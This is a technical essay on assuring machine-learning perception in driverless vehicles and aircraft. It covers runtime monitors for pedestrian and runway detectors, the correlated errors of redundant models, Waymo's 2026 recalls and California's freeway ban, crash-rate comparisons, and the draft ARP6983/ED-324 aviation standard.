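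Finally, a monitor can check the detector's outputs for consistency across successive frames. It matches each bounding box with the nearest one in the next frame, and raises an alarm if a pedestrian disappears from the middle of the road with nothing in front to hide them. A monitor could also use the detector's own confidence score, but networks often give high scores to wrong answers.

When the detector misses a person entirely, it produces no box, score or track for the box monitor and the consistency check to examine. Finding no runway during a landing is suspicious in itself, but finding no people on a street is not, since the street may be empty.

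### An experiment on runway detection

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, published in April 2026, sorts monitors by the threat they address. Operational design domain (ODD) monitors check for conditions the system was not designed for. Out-of-distribution monitors check for unfamiliar inputs within the ODD. "Out-of-model-scope" monitors check the model's internals or outputs for signs that it is failing.

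The researchers tried one monitor of each kind on a small YOLO network that finds the runway in images of a landing. They discarded 36 per cent of the 12,212 synthetic training images because these fell outside the range of positions and angles that defined the ODD. They tested on 2,212 images of 79 other runways. They counted an image as wrong if the network missed the runway or drew a false box. A box counted as correct only if it overlapped the true one by at least 70 per cent.

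They used three measures, each a share of all test images. Safety gain is the share that the model gets wrong and the monitor rejects, and residual hazard is the share that the model gets wrong and the monitor accepts. Availability cost is the share that the model gets right but the monitor rejects. The last column below, calculated from their figures, gives the safety gain from rejecting the same number of images at random.

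| Monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Gain from random rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2% | 0 | 0 |
| Surroundings (position and angles) | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 4.1% |
| Inputs (four image properties) | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 3.9% |
| Internals (boxes) | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 2.1% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 8.2% |

Together, the three monitors halved the number of undetected errors, but they rejected 41 per cent of the images to do so. Among the accepted images, the share that were wrong fell only from 20.2 to 17.7 per cent. The researchers emphasise how well the monitors complement each other, but only the internals monitor did much better than chance.

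This is not an entirely fair test of the other two, because nobody had claimed that the network would work outside its ODD, and the input monitor is meant for spoiled images. In a second test the researchers added blur, fog, noise and excess brightness. With the strongest defocus blur, the network was wrong on 61.6 per cent of images, and the input monitor caught every error only because it rejected every image. In moderate fog it caught about three-quarters of the errors but needlessly rejected 58.7 per cent of all images. The researchers conclude that availability is still too low for safety-critical use. However, they judged each image separately, and a system that combined several frames of the same approach might do better.

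### A monitor trained on missed people

*Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) describes a monitor trained specifically to predict when a YOLO object detector has missed a person. The monitor converts the detector's internal features into a vector of 64 numbers, and does the same with the features of DINO, a general-purpose vision network. Training makes the two vectors point in similar directions when the detector has found everyone in the image, and in different directions when it has missed someone. In operation, a wide angle between them triggers an alarm.

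The detector found 64.3 per cent of the people in ordinary photographs. It found 84.5 per cent of those in the images that the monitor accepted when its threshold was set for a 5 per cent false-alarm rate. When three standard methods for spotting unfamiliar inputs screened the images instead, the detector found only 65.1 to 65.5 per cent, because most of the misses were in familiar kinds of image. This suggests that a monitor for unfamiliar images would fail to flag many of the images in which the shuttle's detector misses pedestrians.

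The gain was smaller on images of rain, snow and fog, from 66.1 to 71.4 per cent. Across six unusual types of image, including cartoons and tattoos, the average rose from 29.1 to 34.2 per cent. The paper's closing claim of 85 per cent on "novel visual domains" therefore does not match its results. The monitor must also run a second large network, and the added delay may be too long for a moving vehicle.

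### Confidence tied to the operating conditions

A detector's uncertainty can also depend on the weather. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, combine the two for a self-parking car. They start with a hazard, such as failing to detect a pedestrian, and draw a fault tree of the conditions that could lead to it. They then turn the tree into a Bayesian network, in which each variable has a table of probabilities that depend on the variables feeding into it.

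Suppose that in the present rain there is a 5 per cent chance that the shuttle's lens is too wet and a 2 per cent chance that the scene is too dark. If either condition spoils the image and the two are independent, the network calculates the probability of a spoiled image as 1 − 0.95 × 0.98, or 6.9 per cent. A new reading from the rain gauge changes the 5 per cent figure and therefore the result.

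Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance add a variable for how well the training data cover the relevant scenarios and another for the model's uncertainty. They estimate this uncertainty with Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the same image through the network several times with different neurons switched off at random. Large variation in the outputs indicates high uncertainty.

The method was demonstrated in a driving simulator, where a script changed the weather while the Bayesian network calculated a confidence value. That value was not compared with the detector's actual errors, so the demonstration shows only that the calculation runs. A proper test would take the moments when the confidence was near 0.9 and check whether the detector was right in about nine out of ten of them.

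Experts supply the first probability tables, and simulation data can refine the ODD limits. The refined limits need human review because the rules can contradict each other. One published rule excludes speeds above about 44 km/h in certain light, but another allows speeds above about 57 km/h in the same light unless rain is heavy, so a car travelling at 60 km/h in that light and in dry weather would be both inside and outside the ODD.

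### Missed alarms and needless stops

Every monitor has a threshold, and adjusting it to catch more wrong outputs also causes more false alarms. Suppose a version of the shuttle's detector misses 1 person in 1,000, and the shuttle stops whenever its monitor raises an alarm. The table covers 100,000 encounters, or about 4,500 hours of service. Its figures are invented, on the assumption that one in ten uncaught misses ends in a collision and one in 500 needless stops throws a passenger to the floor.

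| Threshold | Misses caught | Misses left | Needless stops | Collisions | Falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 0 | 100 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Lenient | 50 | 50 | 100 | 5 | 0.2 |
| Medium | 80 | 20 | 1,000 | 2 | 2 |
| Strict | 95 | 5 | 5,000 | 0.5 | 10 |

The medium threshold is best if a fall counts as much as a collision, while the strict threshold is best if a collision is as bad as ten falls. But the strict threshold stops the shuttle needlessly about once an hour, and only one in 54 of its alarms is real, so a remote operator would soon stop taking them seriously.

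The engineers can reduce the trade-off by matching the response to the strength of the alarm. The shuttle could slow to walking pace after a weak alarm and stop only after a strong one. Slowing down gently rarely hurts anyone, so the shuttle can do it often.

Whether rejecting an output is safe also depends on how the system responds to the rejection. In the SMIRK trial, the filter rejected some detections of real pedestrians, which left the system with no detection to brake for. When a monitor flags a detection as unreliable, the vehicle should drive more cautiously rather than discard the detection.

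### Why redundant models fail together

Engineers often protect a system against a failing part by installing a duplicate. If two detectors each miss 1 person in 1,000 and their misses are independent, both will miss the same person 1 time in a million. But if a tenth of each detector's misses share a cause, such as low sun behind the pedestrian, both will miss the same person about 1 time in 10,000, a hundred times as often as if their misses were independent. A third detector with the same weakness would miss those people too.

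Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help…*, give the general formula for two models that are each rarely wrong, with probability p:

P(both wrong) ≈ ρ × p + p²

Here ρ is the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always coincide. Unless ρ is about as small as p, the first term dominates.

Separately written conventional programs can also fail on the same inputs. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) cites classical studies in which this happened because the programs shared a specification or because the inputs were difficult. Learned models can share training images and labelling habits too.

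Gottschalk and colleagues measured the error correlation between pairs of small image classifiers. On handwritten letters it was 0.71 when both networks learned from the same images and 0.58 when they learned from separate ones. On small colour photographs it was about 0.74 and 0.65. At a correlation of 0.58, two letter classifiers that are each wrong 10 per cent of the time would both be wrong on about 6 per cent of letters, compared with 1 per cent if their errors were independent. The researchers could train networks to have uncorrelated errors, but each network then became less accurate.

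Changing the architecture made almost no difference in these experiments, though the change was only one extra layer. *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Sarna and Lin, 2025), a study for the reinsurer Munich RE, compared more varied designs. The errors of two similar image networks were strongly correlated with each other but only weakly correlated with those of quite different kinds of model. Both studies used small models or little training data, so their exact values may not carry over to a good pedestrian detector.

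Larger detectors show a similar pattern. Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, ran several on 2,000 images from a driving simulator and measured the average share of detections and missed objects that every detector got wrong:

| Combination | Errors shared by all |
|---|---|
| One YOLO detector | 19.4% |
| Two versions of YOLO | 15.6% |
| YOLO and FCOS, a different design | 7.8% |
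| Five different designs | 4.4% |
| One YOLO detector with five cameras | 9.7% |

If five detectors each had the first one's error rate and failed independently, all five would be wrong together in only 0.03 per cent of cases. The cameras were at most 1.2 metres apart, which may be why different designs helped more than extra viewpoints.

These figures are also the best that any voting rule could achieve. A shuttle that brakes when any detector reports a person will miss fewer people, but brake for more lamp posts, than one that waits for all the detectors to agree. Voting may help little even when models' errors have low overlap. In *FailBench* (2026), which tests models that judge whether a robot has completed its task, the errors of any two models overlapped by only 28 per cent on average, yet a vote among the best three raised the score from 0.76 to 0.78.

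Failures are far less correlated between detectors that use different sensors than between networks that share one. Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, ran a camera detector and a laser-scanner (LiDAR) detector over the same recorded streets. Within 10 metres, the camera detector missed 18.7 per cent of objects, the laser detector missed 15.6 per cent, and both missed 5.2 per cent. If their misses had been independent, both would have missed 2.9 per cent. These figures give a correlation of about 0.16, which is still high enough to dominate the formula when both detectors are reliable. A parked van, for example, can hide a child from both sensors. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) adds that software faults such as frozen or delayed frames can corrupt the data before the vehicle combines its sensors.

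### What the shuttle does after an alarm

The quickest fallback is a simple conventional function. A laser scanner can measure the distance to objects ahead, and a short program can brake if anything solid in the shuttle's path is too close. At 15 km an hour, with half a second to react and gentle braking at 2 metres per second squared, the shuttle stops in about 6.4 metres, so a limit of 7 metres would be enough. This function doesn't require a definition of a pedestrian, but it also makes the shuttle brake for harmless objects such as cardboard boxes.

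If the detector loses someone it has already found, the shuttle can use the person's last position, stored by a tracking program, and treat them as still nearby. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a tracker that drops an object after 9 missed detections in a row. In its scenario, a car approaching a stopped vehicle crashes after 5 more missed detections. At ten frames a second, the shuttle would travel almost 4 metres during 9 missed frames, and a pedestrian could walk more than a metre, so the stored position goes out of date quickly. This fallback also cannot help when the detector has never found the person.

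A remote operator is slower still. If the operator needs five seconds to look at the right screen and understand the scene, a shuttle at full speed travels 21 metres in that time. The operator is more useful for deciding whether the shuttle can go on once it has stopped. If it cannot, the remaining option is a minimal risk condition, such as waiting in a lay-by.

The choice of fallback affects how much redundancy the vehicle needs. Ferreira and Fallahi (2026), in *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture*, modelled a driverless vehicle with eight sensors. The design failed their safety requirements when it had to keep driving after losing its cameras, laser scanners or radars, but passed when it only had to reach a minimal risk condition. All their inputs are synthetic, and they left out the cost of stranded vehicles. The reasoning still holds for the shuttle, which needs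 less backup if it can stop almost anywhere than if it must first drive out of a tunnel.

### Whether the monitor now carries the burden

Using a learned monitor to check a learned detector may leave engineers with two components that lack a specification instead of one. Zimmermann and colleagues' monitor, for example, depends on a large vision network that may also fail on scenes far from its training data.

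Defenders of monitoring can reply that the monitor has a less demanding target. If the detector misses 1 person in 1,000 and the monitor overlooks 1 in 10 of those misses, together they miss 1 person in 10,000. By the zero-failure bound, supporting the 1-in-10 figure requires testing the monitor on 29 of the detector's misses and having it catch them all.

Those misses are hard to find. They must be representative, since a monitor that works well on average may still fail in the same low sun as the detector. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, collecting 29 misses takes about 29,000 encounters, roughly as many as testing the detector and monitor together for 1 in 10,000. The monitor therefore makes the shuttle safer without greatly reducing the testing needed to prove it. Gottschalk and colleagues found the same for redundant models. To show that two 1-in-1,000 detectors are independent enough to support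 a claim of 1 in a million, a team would need about 2.7 million observations, almost as many as for testing the pair directly.

A better reply is that a monitor can use fixed rules instead of a learned model, and can do a different job from the detector. The rule about solid objects within 7 metres and the limits on rain and speed all have specifications that engineers can check. If these rules alone can prevent most collisions, the safety case can rest largely on conventional software. The detector then has the easier task of anticipating when people will enter the shuttle's path, and its mistakes matter less.

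That works as long as the danger is visible in time. If a child steps out between parked vans 3 metres ahead, a shuttle travelling at 15 km/h cannot stop in time, whichever component detects the child first. At 5 km/h, it stops in about 1.2 metres.

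## Robotaxi recalls and domain restrictions in 2026

Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, runs the largest robotaxi service in the United States. It operates in 15 cities, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). During 2026 Waymo filed at least four recalls with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety. In a recall of this kind, the company declares a safety defect, then changes the software or restricts where and when the cars may drive. The cars rarely have to return to a workshop. The filings are a few pages long, but they record how a large operator adjusts its operating domain when something goes wrong.

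### From a flooded road to closed freeways

On 20 April an empty Waymo car in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water it might be unable to cross, slowed down and kept going. That day Waymo narrowed its cars' "approved scope of operation", a term similar to ODD. It used weather-related controls and map changes to keep them off faster roads when and where flooding was more likely. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles. NHTSA replied that Waymo had not yet supplied the final remedy and would have to amend its report.

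The next recall concerned freeway driving. Knutsson notes in *Waymo recalls robotaxis over construction-zone risk* that Waymo had opened its freeway service to public riders only in November 2025. One car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix. Waymo restricted freeway driving while it improved its handling of closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones marking a closed lane and entered lanes where construction was under way. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day.

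The resulting recall covered 3,871 vehicles, all those able to use freeways without a driver. In its original report to NHTSA, dated 17 June, Waymo promised better software in general terms. The amended version of 2 July, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), describes software that recognises construction zones better, gives them more appropriate priority over other freeway hazards, and slows the car when it may be inside one. Waymo also improved its identification of planned closures and let remote staff do more to help a car that had entered one. It began installing the update on 16 June, started to resume freeway driving on 25 June, and had updated every driverless vehicle by 29 June.

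*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November. Around the same time, three Waymo cars entered a construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. A day later, another car tried to overtake police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Highway 280, and briefly drove onto the shoulder.

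California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from every freeway in the state from 11 November, calling its driverless freeway operation "an imminent hazard to public safety". A spokesperson told the broadcaster KQED that the latest incidents had followed earlier restrictions and corrective actions taken after incidents on 18 May. KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* reports that the order will stand until Waymo shows that it has effectively corrected the problem. Waymo then paused freeway driving everywhere else. The company had offered freeway driving in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

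On 19 November Waymo filed two recalls, each apparently covering its whole driverless fleet of 4,488 vehicles. The first concerned closed freeway lanes, and because Waymo had no software remedy ready, it kept the cars off freeways in the meantime. The second concerned junctions where a police officer or emergency worker directs traffic. It followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer's directions and the officer was then temporarily obstructed.

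Waymo completed a software update on 6 November, three days before the last three entries. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), a Reuters report, links this update to the recall over manual traffic control, not to closed lanes, so those entries are not evidence that it failed. The June update should have prevented the autumn entries.

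In early December, Waymo's cars were still confined to surface streets. The company had set no date for their return to freeways, according to *Waymo's Robotaxi Rollout Is Losing Momentum* (Faisal, 2026), which summarises a Wall Street Journal report.

### Whether a closed lane was inside the domain

Freeways were inside Waymo's chosen operating domain. Companies that report a robotaxi crash to NHTSA must state whether the car was within its ODD. Waymo answered "Yes" for a crash on a freeway in clear weather in a May 2026 report, reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026). That crash did not involve a closure, so the report shows only that the freeway itself was within the ODD.

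The recall filings do not fully list the conditions in which the cars were permitted to drive, so an outsider cannot check whether closed lanes were included. However, Waymo's remedy was software to recognise construction zones and stay out of them, which makes sense only if it expected its cars to encounter such zones. Approaching a closure was therefore almost certainly within their operating domain, but driving inside the closed lane was outside it, and the cars failed to detect the boundary.

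This matters for responsibility. Waymo could have argued that closed lanes were outside its ODD, but it declared a defect instead.

The Phoenix construction was planned, so the road authority had the dates and locations of the closures in advance. Waymo could use such information to block a ramp on its maps, much as the dispatcher keeps the shuttle in the depot on market days. Waymo's June remedy included operational changes for this purpose. A map helps less if the contractor starts early or closes a different lane, and then the cones and signs may be the only warning. Nobody could have mapped the police manoeuvre on Highway 280 in advance, so the car had to recognise it on the spot or stop and get help.

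Every car in a fleet can receive a warning as soon as one of them gets into trouble. If Waymo's staff had learned of the first of the seven entries on 18 May quickly enough, they might have diverted the other six. The filing gives no times of day, so it is unclear whether they had the chance.

Keeping cars off all freeways is a crude way to avoid closed lanes, but it does not depend on the car recognising a closure, which some of the cars had failed to do. The same reasoning supports the flood restrictions, since the San Antonio car detected the water and still did not stop.

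The flood restriction is harder to get right than a freeway ban because it depends on predicting where water will collect. A month after the restriction took effect, Waymo suspended service in Atlanta because its cars had trouble with flooding there, according to a headline in Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalling 3,900 Robotaxis Over Risk of Entering Closed Construction Zones* (2026).

A narrower domain also does not remove all the risk of the journeys it excludes. A passenger who would have taken the freeway may now ride for longer through junctions and past pedestrians, and construction crews close city streets too. The ban protects freeway workers from Waymo's cars, but its effect on total harm depends on how much harm the extra miles on surface streets cause compared with the freeway miles they replace.

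### Why the updates did not end the failures

Thirteen entries into closed lanes over the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May led to the June recall, and eleven over the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November led to the November recall. The similar totals do not show that the update had no effect, because the fleet had grown and Waymo had restricted freeway driving for part of the spring. Comparing the two periods properly requires knowing how many closures the cars passed correctly in each. If, for example, they met 1,000 closures in the spring and 5,000 in the autumn, the entry rate would have fallen from 1.3 per cent to 0.22 per cent.

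All 13 of the spring entries also happened on three dates. Cars that run the same software are likely to make the same mistake at the same badly marked closure, so seven entries in one day may contain little more information than one. Validation has the same weakness if it consists of many simulated runs past one arrangement of cones.

Waymo's filings do not describe how it tested the June update. They contain slightly more about an earlier repair, for school buses. American drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights, and in autumn 2025 some Waymo cars stopped but set off again too soon. Waymo traced this to a release dated 20 August 2025. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the release changed how the software predicted other road users' behaviour. The cars already had a feature for getting out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles.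 With the new predictions, the software sometimes determined that the car was blocking the school bus, so the car drove on to clear the bus's path.

The fault arose when engineers combined the older feature with better prediction. Neither was obviously wrong by itself, since the older feature had not caused this behaviour before and better prediction sounds purely beneficial. This is an example of how an update can weaken evidence about functions that nobody meant to change.

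Waymo prepared a fix outside its normal release schedule and, after what it called "successful validation", installed it between 5 and 17 November 2025. By Waymo's account, the fix worked, since the last of the 12 citations it linked to the fault was dated 14 November, before the installation was complete.

The school district in Austin, where many of the violations took place, disagreed. It complained to Waymo that the updates were "clearly not working as intended", as quoted in Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. In one case, a car passed a stopped bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. Topka, the director of NHTSA's defects office, wrote to the company about 19 documented incidents. She asked whether it had fixed the software and whether it had stopped operating at certain times as requested, which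 would have further restricted the domain. A year later NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had failed. Most of the violations it is examining happened after Waymo said the remedy was in place.

Both accounts could be correct. The fix may have removed the fault that Waymo found, while cars continued to pass buses for other reasons, such as failing to detect the lights around a bend. A test designed around a diagnosed fault can show that the fault is gone, but not that the cars now behave correctly around all school buses.

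The same may have happened with closed lanes. The June recall covered construction zones, while Waymo described the November recall more broadly, as covering unusual circumstances in which a car enters a closed lane and keeps driving. A crew can close a lane with signs, cones, barriers, parked trucks or a police car. An update tested on the closed lanes that cars entered in the spring could handle those arrangements well and still fail on others.

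### A low crash rate and a repeated failure

In June 2026, when Waymo had driven 170 million miles, it claimed 13 times fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers, as The American Bazaar (2026) reported. By September it claimed 95 per cent fewer serious crashes. Thirteen times fewer is a reduction of 92 per cent, so the later figure is better if both use the same definition.

Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), most of them Waymo employees, set out the method behind such figures in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*. They counted the crashes of driverless cars in four cities up to January 2025, whoever was at fault, and sorted them by outcome, such as any injury, an airbag deployment or a serious injury. They then used police records and estimates of traffic volume to estimate how many crashes human drivers would have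 had over the same distance in the same areas, correcting for minor crashes that drivers never report. The driverless cars had 85 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries than that estimate, and 92 per cent fewer that injured a pedestrian.

The insurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo on a comparison that used liability claims instead of police records. Over 25.3 million miles, it found 92 per cent fewer bodily injury claims. Two quite different measures therefore show a difference in the same direction, and the differences are too large for small errors in the benchmark to explain.

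There are reasonable objections. Waymo's staff took part in both studies. A robotaxi could be safer than the average human driver and still be more dangerous than a sober driver in a new car with automatic braking. Philip Koopman, a vehicle-safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, has long argued that robotaxis have driven too few miles to support claims about deaths. At the death rate in RAND's calculation, human drivers would have about a 16 per cent chance of driving 170 million miles without a death.

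Two further limits matter more for closed lanes. Kusano and colleagues compared driving only on surface streets, so their results provide no evidence about freeways. Waymo also accumulated its miles with many software versions. The August 2025 release had a fault that earlier versions lacked, so their years of good results could not have revealed it.

Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in any of the 11 November entries, so even a perfect crash study would have missed them. The lack of collisions is weak evidence that entering a closed lane is safe. If a car that does so had a 5 per cent chance of hitting someone, 11 entries would still pass without a collision 57 per cent of the time. With 95 per cent confidence, 11 entries without a collision show only that the chance is below about 24 per cent, and this limit would be higher if the three entries on 9 November were really one event.

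One collision would hardly change the average either. The factor of 13 could mean, for example, that robotaxis had 3 serious-injury crashes over Waymo's miles where human drivers would have had 39. If a car then killed a road worker, the count would rise to 4, and the company could still report almost ten times fewer serious crashes than human drivers. The average is a fair measure of whether replacing human drivers would reduce injuries overall, but it doesn't measure the risk to a worker behind the cones, who bears all of the risk from closed-lane entries and gets little of the benefit from fewer collisions at junctions.

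Waymo has sometimes presented its crash statistics together with evidence of a specific failure. When it announced the school-bus recall, its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, cited twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, according to Campus Safety's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses*. He added that high standards also meant recognising when the cars' behaviour should be better. California's regulator evidently gave repeated failure more weight than the crash statistics. It acted on a hazard to workers without waiting for a crash, and its order allowed the rest of Waymo's service in the state to continue.

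A better comparison for closed lanes would be how often human drivers enter them. Waymo's safety board looked at a similar human figure for school buses before deciding on that recall. The June filing includes no such figure for construction zones, so readers can't judge from it whether the cars were better or worse than people at staying out of closed lanes.

### What the filings cannot separate

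A robotaxi service relies on learned components as well as maps, hand-written rules, remote staff and decisions about where to send the cars. The filings contain only hints about which of these failed.

| Failure | Waymo's account | Possible source |
|---|---|---|
| School buses, autumn 2025 | New predictions triggered a feature for clearing the way | Prediction, planning, or the two together |
| Flooded road, April 2026 | Car detected the water and slowed, but did not stop | Planning, or a poor estimate of the depth |
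| Phoenix ramps, April 2026 | Cars did not recognise the closure signs | Perception, or missing map information |
| Bay Area lanes, May 2026 | Wrong priority for other hazards "and/or" failure to recognise the zone | Planning, perception or both |
| Officer directing traffic | Car followed directions, then something obstructed the officer | Perception, memory or planning |

Waymo left the cause section blank in its filings on school buses, floods and construction zones, and did not mention machine learning in any of them. These events should not all be counted as failures of learned perception, because in San Antonio the car detected the hazard and a perfect detector might have made no difference. The June remedy changed recognition, priorities, speed, map information and remote assistance at about the same time, so an outsider could not have told which change was responsible even if the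 entries had stopped.

Investigators with access to a car's records can sometimes separate these factors. In March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the system had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian, partly because its designers had not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking during automated driving, and the safety driver was looking at her phone.

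The same board is now investigating two Waymo incidents from January 2026. In one, Waymo cars passed a stopped school bus. In the other, a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries.

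## Where standards for machine-learning components agree and where they do not

Engineers and regulators largely agree on what makes machine-learning components hard to assure. When they say, as they often do, that there is no consensus on how to assure them, the disagreement is about how much evidence would overcome the difficulty. The shuttle's makers therefore know fairly well what evidence to collect, but nobody can tell them when they have enough.

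### An agreed diagnosis

In 2019 SAE International and EUROCAE, a European standards body for aviation equipment, set up a joint committee on AI in aircraft and air traffic control, with members from industry, aviation authorities and universities. The committee's first publication was a "statement of concerns", SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021). SAE International describes it as a gap analysis of how and why existing standards "cannot be reliably used" to certify AI. According to Warwick's *Standards Developers Identify Concerns, Next Steps For Certifying AI*, it concludes that those standards are inadequate for safety-critical systems and that the industry needs new means of compliance, which are methods that a regulator accepts as showing that an applicant has met a rule.

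In *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), prepared for an August 2025 meeting with the FAA, the SAE International and EUROCAE committee lists three concerns: data do much of what requirements would normally do, people cannot directly understand the resulting model, and the model's low-level design does not trace to any functional need. The committee calls this list an "industry consensus".

The committee has an interest in describing its own findings that way, but others support the description. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who all work for aircraft or equipment manufacturers, report in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that both the FAA and EASA have endorsed the statement of concerns, along with an earlier industry study from 2020. They add a concern about connecting learned components to ordinary ones. For example, the shuttle's detector might pass the braking program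 a box with a score of 0.7, and somebody has to decide what a program with fixed rules should do with it.

Groups outside the committee have arrived at similar lists. *Toward a Machine Learning Development Lifecycle for Product Certification and Approval* compares several of them, including AMLAS and the 2019 lifecycle survey, with the objectives in the draft aviation standard.

The agreement does not extend to whether AI systems are deterministic. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, which describes the committee's European half, attributes "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities" to AI systems. Bezzecchi and colleagues reject this view because a trained model's outputs are neither random nor unpredictable. They are right about a detector with fixed parameters, which draws the same boxes when given the same image twice, apart from small rounding differences on some processors. The uncertainty is about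 which images the detector will encounter on the street and whether it has learned to handle them.

### An aviation standard, seven years on

The committee has spent most of its time on a document that SAE calls ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls ED-324. An earlier version of EUROCAE's working-group page, *WG-114*, gave a publication target of 31 December 2025. By August 2025 SAE and EUROCAE were aiming for June 2026. In late October 2026 EUROCAE still listed ED-324 as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026.

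SAE's first ballot on the text closed on 7 April 2025 and drew about 1,800 comments. That number is hard to interpret because a comment can be anything from a punctuation fix to a rejection of the whole approach. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) then invited outsiders to comment until mid-September, and the committee planned a second SAE ballot for March 2026.

The document's title has become more modest over the same period. SAE changed the prefix of its number from AS, for aerospace standard, to ARP, for aerospace recommended practice. EUROCAE used to call it a "process standard" for certification approval and now lists it as "considerations" for development and assurance. A recommended practice can still be very influential if regulators accept it, as they accept DO-178C for software.

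The August 2025 draft covers only models trained by supervised learning, that is, from labelled examples like the shuttle's images, and only if the model stays fixed after release. It applies only up to development assurance level C, or the equivalent grades for air traffic control. A developer must still analyse the hazards in the usual way, and cannot use the document if that analysis calls for level A or B. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the committee has not agreed on guidance for those levels. A later issue is supposed to add techniques such as reinforcement learning. EUROCAE expects separate reports on human factors and information security by the end of 2026, and on worked use cases and reinforcement learning in mid-2027.

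SAE International and EUROCAE say the limit at level C guards against the uncertainties of a new technology. The amount of operating evidence needed at each level also supports the limit. Level C normally applies to failures that the FAA allows about once in 100,000 flight hours. By the zero-failure bound, showing that rate with 95 per cent confidence takes about 300,000 hours without such a failure, which 100 aircraft would accumulate in a year if each flew 3,000 hours. Level B takes 30 million hours, and level A takes 3 billion. Operating evidence can therefore make up for some of the missing traceability at level C, but hardly any of it at level A.

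Even with this limit, designers may be able to use machine learning in functions whose failure could be catastrophic. Aviation's guideline for developing whole systems, ARP4754B, lets them assign level C to one part if an independent part, developed to level A, guards against the same failure. For example, they could pair a learned runway detector at level C with a conventional check at level A. But EASA does not allow a lower level merely because the learned part sits within a larger system, so the designers would have to show that the two parts really are independent.

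### The ML constituent and the work around it

The draft is organised around the "ML constituent", which is one or more models and the data processing they need to run. For the shuttle, the constituent would include the network, the code that shrinks each camera image to 256 by 256 pixels, and the code that discards boxes with low scores. It would not include the camera or the braking program. The constituent may be split among several pieces of software and hardware, or be part of a single program.

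This boundary tells developers where to change methods. They use conventional engineering for the system above the constituent and for the ordinary software and hardware that implement it. In between, they follow a lifecycle written for machine learning:

1. They define the constituent's requirements and its logical architecture.
2. They set quality criteria for the data, collect and prepare them, and divide them into separate sets.
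3. They build, train and optimise the model.
4. They validate the requirements and verify the data sets, the data processing and the trained model.
5. They implement the model on the aircraft's own computers and check that it still performs as it did after training.

A diagram of conventional development forms a V, descending from system requirements to code and rising again through testing. The draft puts a V for learning next to a V for implementation, so engineers call the result a W.

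The last step involves more than rerunning the old tests. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that engineers have to put the parts together before they can confirm that the implemented model matches the trained one, because examining individual items cannot show this. For example, if one processor prepares the shuttle's images and another runs the network, each program could meet its own specification while a difference in rounding between them moves every bounding box by several pixels.

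The committee's treatment of errors is less satisfactory. SAE International and EUROCAE hold that a deployed model is software, and is "either correct and qualified" or incorrect and not qualified. They also treat safety in machine learning as meeting agreed performance thresholds, with some errors accepted. These positions are consistent only if the requirement permits mistakes. If the shuttle's detector may miss one person in 1,000, a version that misses one in 2,000 is correct, even when it misses somebody. Much of the safety argument then depends on who chose that limit and why. The draft ties the amount of work to the severity of a failure, but that does not provide a threshold for a particular model.

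### Europe writes rules first

The European Union's AI Act requires aviation rules to take account of its requirements for high-risk AI, and Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA was worried the joint standard would arrive too late to support them. In November 2025, without waiting for the committee, EASA published a notice of proposed amendment, NPA 2025-07, containing draft specifications for trustworthy AI. It took public comments on the draft from 10 November 2025 to 10 March 2026.

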